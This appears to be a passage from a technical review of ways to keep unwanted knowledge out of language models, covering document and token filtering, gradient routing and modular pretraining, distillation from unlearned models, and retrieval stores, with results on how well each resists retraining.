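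### Filtering the training text

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove the relevant documents before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with documents related to biological threats and some without.

Their filter has two stages. A language model compiled key terms from about 24,000 papers on the subject, and a simple program flagged every document containing at least two of them. More than 90 per cent of the documents passed this stage without being flagged. A small classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to discard, using less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. In the stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

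They tested the filtered models on WMDP's biology questions, but first had to fix a flaw in the test. Always choosing the longest of the four options gives a score of 46 per cent, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not clearly fall.

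The researchers then tried to teach the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on the biology papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models protected after training could resist. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not raise the filtered models' scores.

This is strong evidence that filtering removes more than unlearning does, but 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle, since the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training material would be harder to obtain than computing power, since WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions. The models were also weak for their size. The researchers stopped training once an unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the original biology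 test.

In the last stage of training, the researchers also added made-up papers with false information about biological threats, expecting them to make the true facts harder to learn. The papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead, perhaps because the models picked up vocabulary that helped them guess.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than tendencies. In earlier studies, removing toxic text from the training data sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests can arise without depending on any particular document.

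### Filtering single tokens

The documents a filter keeps can still contain fragments of the unwanted material, and a model can learn from them. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, but some contained short French quotations, and the model picked up basic French. Removing every page with such a fragment would also remove a lot of harmless text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training data. They tried to keep medicine out of a model while preserving biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They first labelled a sample of tokens using about 600 sparse autoencoder features that respond to medical text. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that it covered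 all of "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole corpus. During pretraining, they either replaced medical tokens with a blank marker or left them in place but did not train the model to predict them.

They express the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same penalty on medical text

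For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, meaning that an unfiltered model would reach the same level in medicine with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size, from 61 million weights upwards. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

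Retraining the models on medical papers gave a less dramatic result. The baseline was a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that redirects internal vectors. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, but the model with filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but they used different subjects, models and rival methods, so the two results don't contradict each other. Medicine also appears in many kinds of web page, so filtering probably leaves more fragments behind than it would for a specialised subject.

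Models can hallucinate about subjects filtered out of their training data. One filtered model produced the claim "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and others produced fluent but false medical advice. Rathi and Radford then trained the models to decline medical questions and answer others. Models trained with replaced tokens declined new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining many ordinary ones. Models trained with filtered documents were poor at distinguishing medical questions from others and refused many harmless ones. It may be easy to train a model to separate subjects it has seen from those it has not, as long as the boundary is sharp.

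Both kinds of filtering require the developer to decide which subject to exclude before pretraining and to recognise it in trillions of tokens. Neither removes knowledge from a model that has already been trained, so neither helps a person who asks for deletion afterwards.

### Confining a subject to chosen weights

Filters misclassify some documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the dangerous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were dangerous. A more lenient filter would let more dangerous text through.

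Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, accepts that some text will get past the filter. The developer keeps all the data but reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and deletes that part after training. Shilov and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It divides the weights into a forget part and a retain part, and treats the training text in three ways:

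- **Text labelled as unwanted** passes through the whole network, but training changes only the forget part.
- **Text labelled as harmless** passes through the network with the forget part switched off, so the retain part learns to work alone.
- **Text without a confident label** trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

At the end, the developer sets all the weights in the forget part to zero.

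Once labelled examples have trained the forget part on the unwanted subject, unlabelled text on that subject activates the forget part and mainly changes the weights there. Researchers call this absorption. As a result, most of the unlabelled text does not teach the retain part the subject, although some can. Shilov and colleagues confirmed absorption by measuring how strongly unlabelled text updated each part of the network.

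The researchers tested the effect of wrong labels on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. When they hid the labels of a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million Spanish tokens trained the whole network. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 per cent of the information had leaked. If they had used filtering instead, the model would have learned in full from all 144 million tokens. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million weights to 64 million, the largest size in this test.

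With perfect labels, filtering remains the better choice because the masked model is worse at English. Its English was about as good as that of a filtered model that had completed 80 per cent of its training.

A second test tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, using the labels that Wikipedia's own software assigns to articles. A weak filter dropped only biology articles, and a strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 or 6 per cent. The table shows how much retraining each model needed to match an unfiltered model at biology.

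| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking was about as durable as filtering, and both lasted about seven times as long as unlearning. Masking's small advantage over the weak filter may come from the masked model's weaker general knowledge. When the researchers compared the masked model with a less fully trained model that had used the weak filter, the two learned at the same rate in the later stages.

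### Larger tests in 2026

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested the idea on models of up to five billion weights, with several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to every feed-forward layer, one for each special subject:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the ordinary feed-forward part and always runs. Each m is 1 if the operator has switched its module on and 0 if not. Text on virology trains the virology module, and in the main experiment it also trained the shared weights half the time. Training the shared weights on this text more often helps the model learn virology but separates the subject less cleanly from the rest of the model.

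The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and another 160 million on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored the model on each subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same penalty. A score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model, so a lower score is better for a deleted subject.

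When every document had a label, GRAM's results were close to those of separate models trained on filtered data. When half the labels were missing, deleted subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. This supports Shilov and colleagues' main claim with a larger model and more realistic subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to five billion weights, although the researchers trained only one model at each size from two billion up. The five-billion model scored unusually high on the subject it was meant to keep, which they attribute to an interaction between model size and the training settings.

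Four modules give 16 combinations from a single training run. A company could serve a hospital with the virology module on and everyone else with it off, or delete the module before publishing the weights. The company would have to train 16 models to get the same choice by filtering.

The retraining test was mild, however. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens to restore each subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many. Roland's team also measured only how well the models predicted text, and did not fine-tune them into assistants. Further training could blur the boundary between modules.

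Gradient routing normally has to start with pretraining, so it cannot separate knowledge that a finished model has already mixed together, though it can control what the model learns next. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) keeps a trained model's weights fixed and directs new learning into added modules, which the developer can then delete. Its experiments used models with 8 billion weights for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for fine-tuning. This could help a company that fears its next round of training will teach the model unwanted behaviors, but it does not remove knowledge from pretraining.

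### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed using a model that has already undergone unlearning as the teacher. If unlearning has only suppressed a fact, the teacher's weights still contain it, but its answers no longer do. A student that starts with random weights and learns only from those answers has little opportunity to acquire the fact, so its weights may not contain it at all.

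According to Rathi and Radford, a student trained this way can match a model that learned only from harmless data. The evidence comes from small models. O'Brien and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues tested at most 500 steps of retraining on models with no more than 500 million weights.

Distillation takes about as much compute as another pretraining run. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token, and running a model takes about two. Distilling into a student of the same size as its teacher therefore takes eight operations, a third more than the six for ordinary retraining. Distillation takes less compute only if the student needs less than three quarters of the tokens, for example because the teacher's full list of probabilities is more informative than a single correct word.

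Those probabilities could also pass on the information the developer wanted to remove. Hu and colleagues showed that an unlearned model's probabilities can reveal a postcode that doesn't appear in its answers. A student model trained on the same probabilities might learn the trace of that postcode. Nobody seems to have tested this on personal details.

Unlike filtering, distillation starts from a finished model and does not require the developer to find every relevant document in the original corpus. The developer still needs a good description of what to forget, an unlearning method that leaves the teacher's other answers intact, and enough text to train the student. Distillation does not change copies of the old model that others have already downloaded.

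### Separate modules and outside stores

A simpler modular design trains a base model on general text and then trains a separate LoRA update on each special subject, so a subject can be deleted by discarding its update. In Roland and colleagues' tests, this worked about as well as GRAM when only one subject was switched on, but results generally got worse when several were. Their special subjects made up only 1 per cent of the data, which suits small updates. An older design, DEMix, gives each subject its own feed-forward part and has no shared one. It did badly when some subjects had little text, because each part had to learn basic language separately.

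All these designs require every subject to be labeled before the model learns it. They suit a few broad subjects that a developer can name in advance, but they are poorly suited to requests from individuals because a developer cannot give each person in a web corpus a module. Exact retraining by shards is also a poor match for such requests.

For individual records, the better option is to keep the information out of the weights. A model with retrieval can read a customer's file when needed, and the company can delete or correct the file like any other. This works with a model that has already been trained, and requires no unlearning as long as the file was never in the training text.

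Deleting a file may leave copies of its contents elsewhere in the system. Suppose an assistant has answered questions about a customer's medical letter. The search index may still hold a vector of the letter, a cache may hold an answer that quotes it, and the assistant's long-term memory may contain a summary. Xu and colleagues warn that such components can bring information back after a developer has removed it from the model, and that most tests examine only the model. A company therefore has to record where each file's contents go and delete those copies too.

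An outside store also can't remove what pretraining put in the weights. It suits a company's private files, which a developer can keep out of the training text. It would not have helped OpenAI with the songs in the GEMA case, since the models could reproduce the lyrics from their weights.
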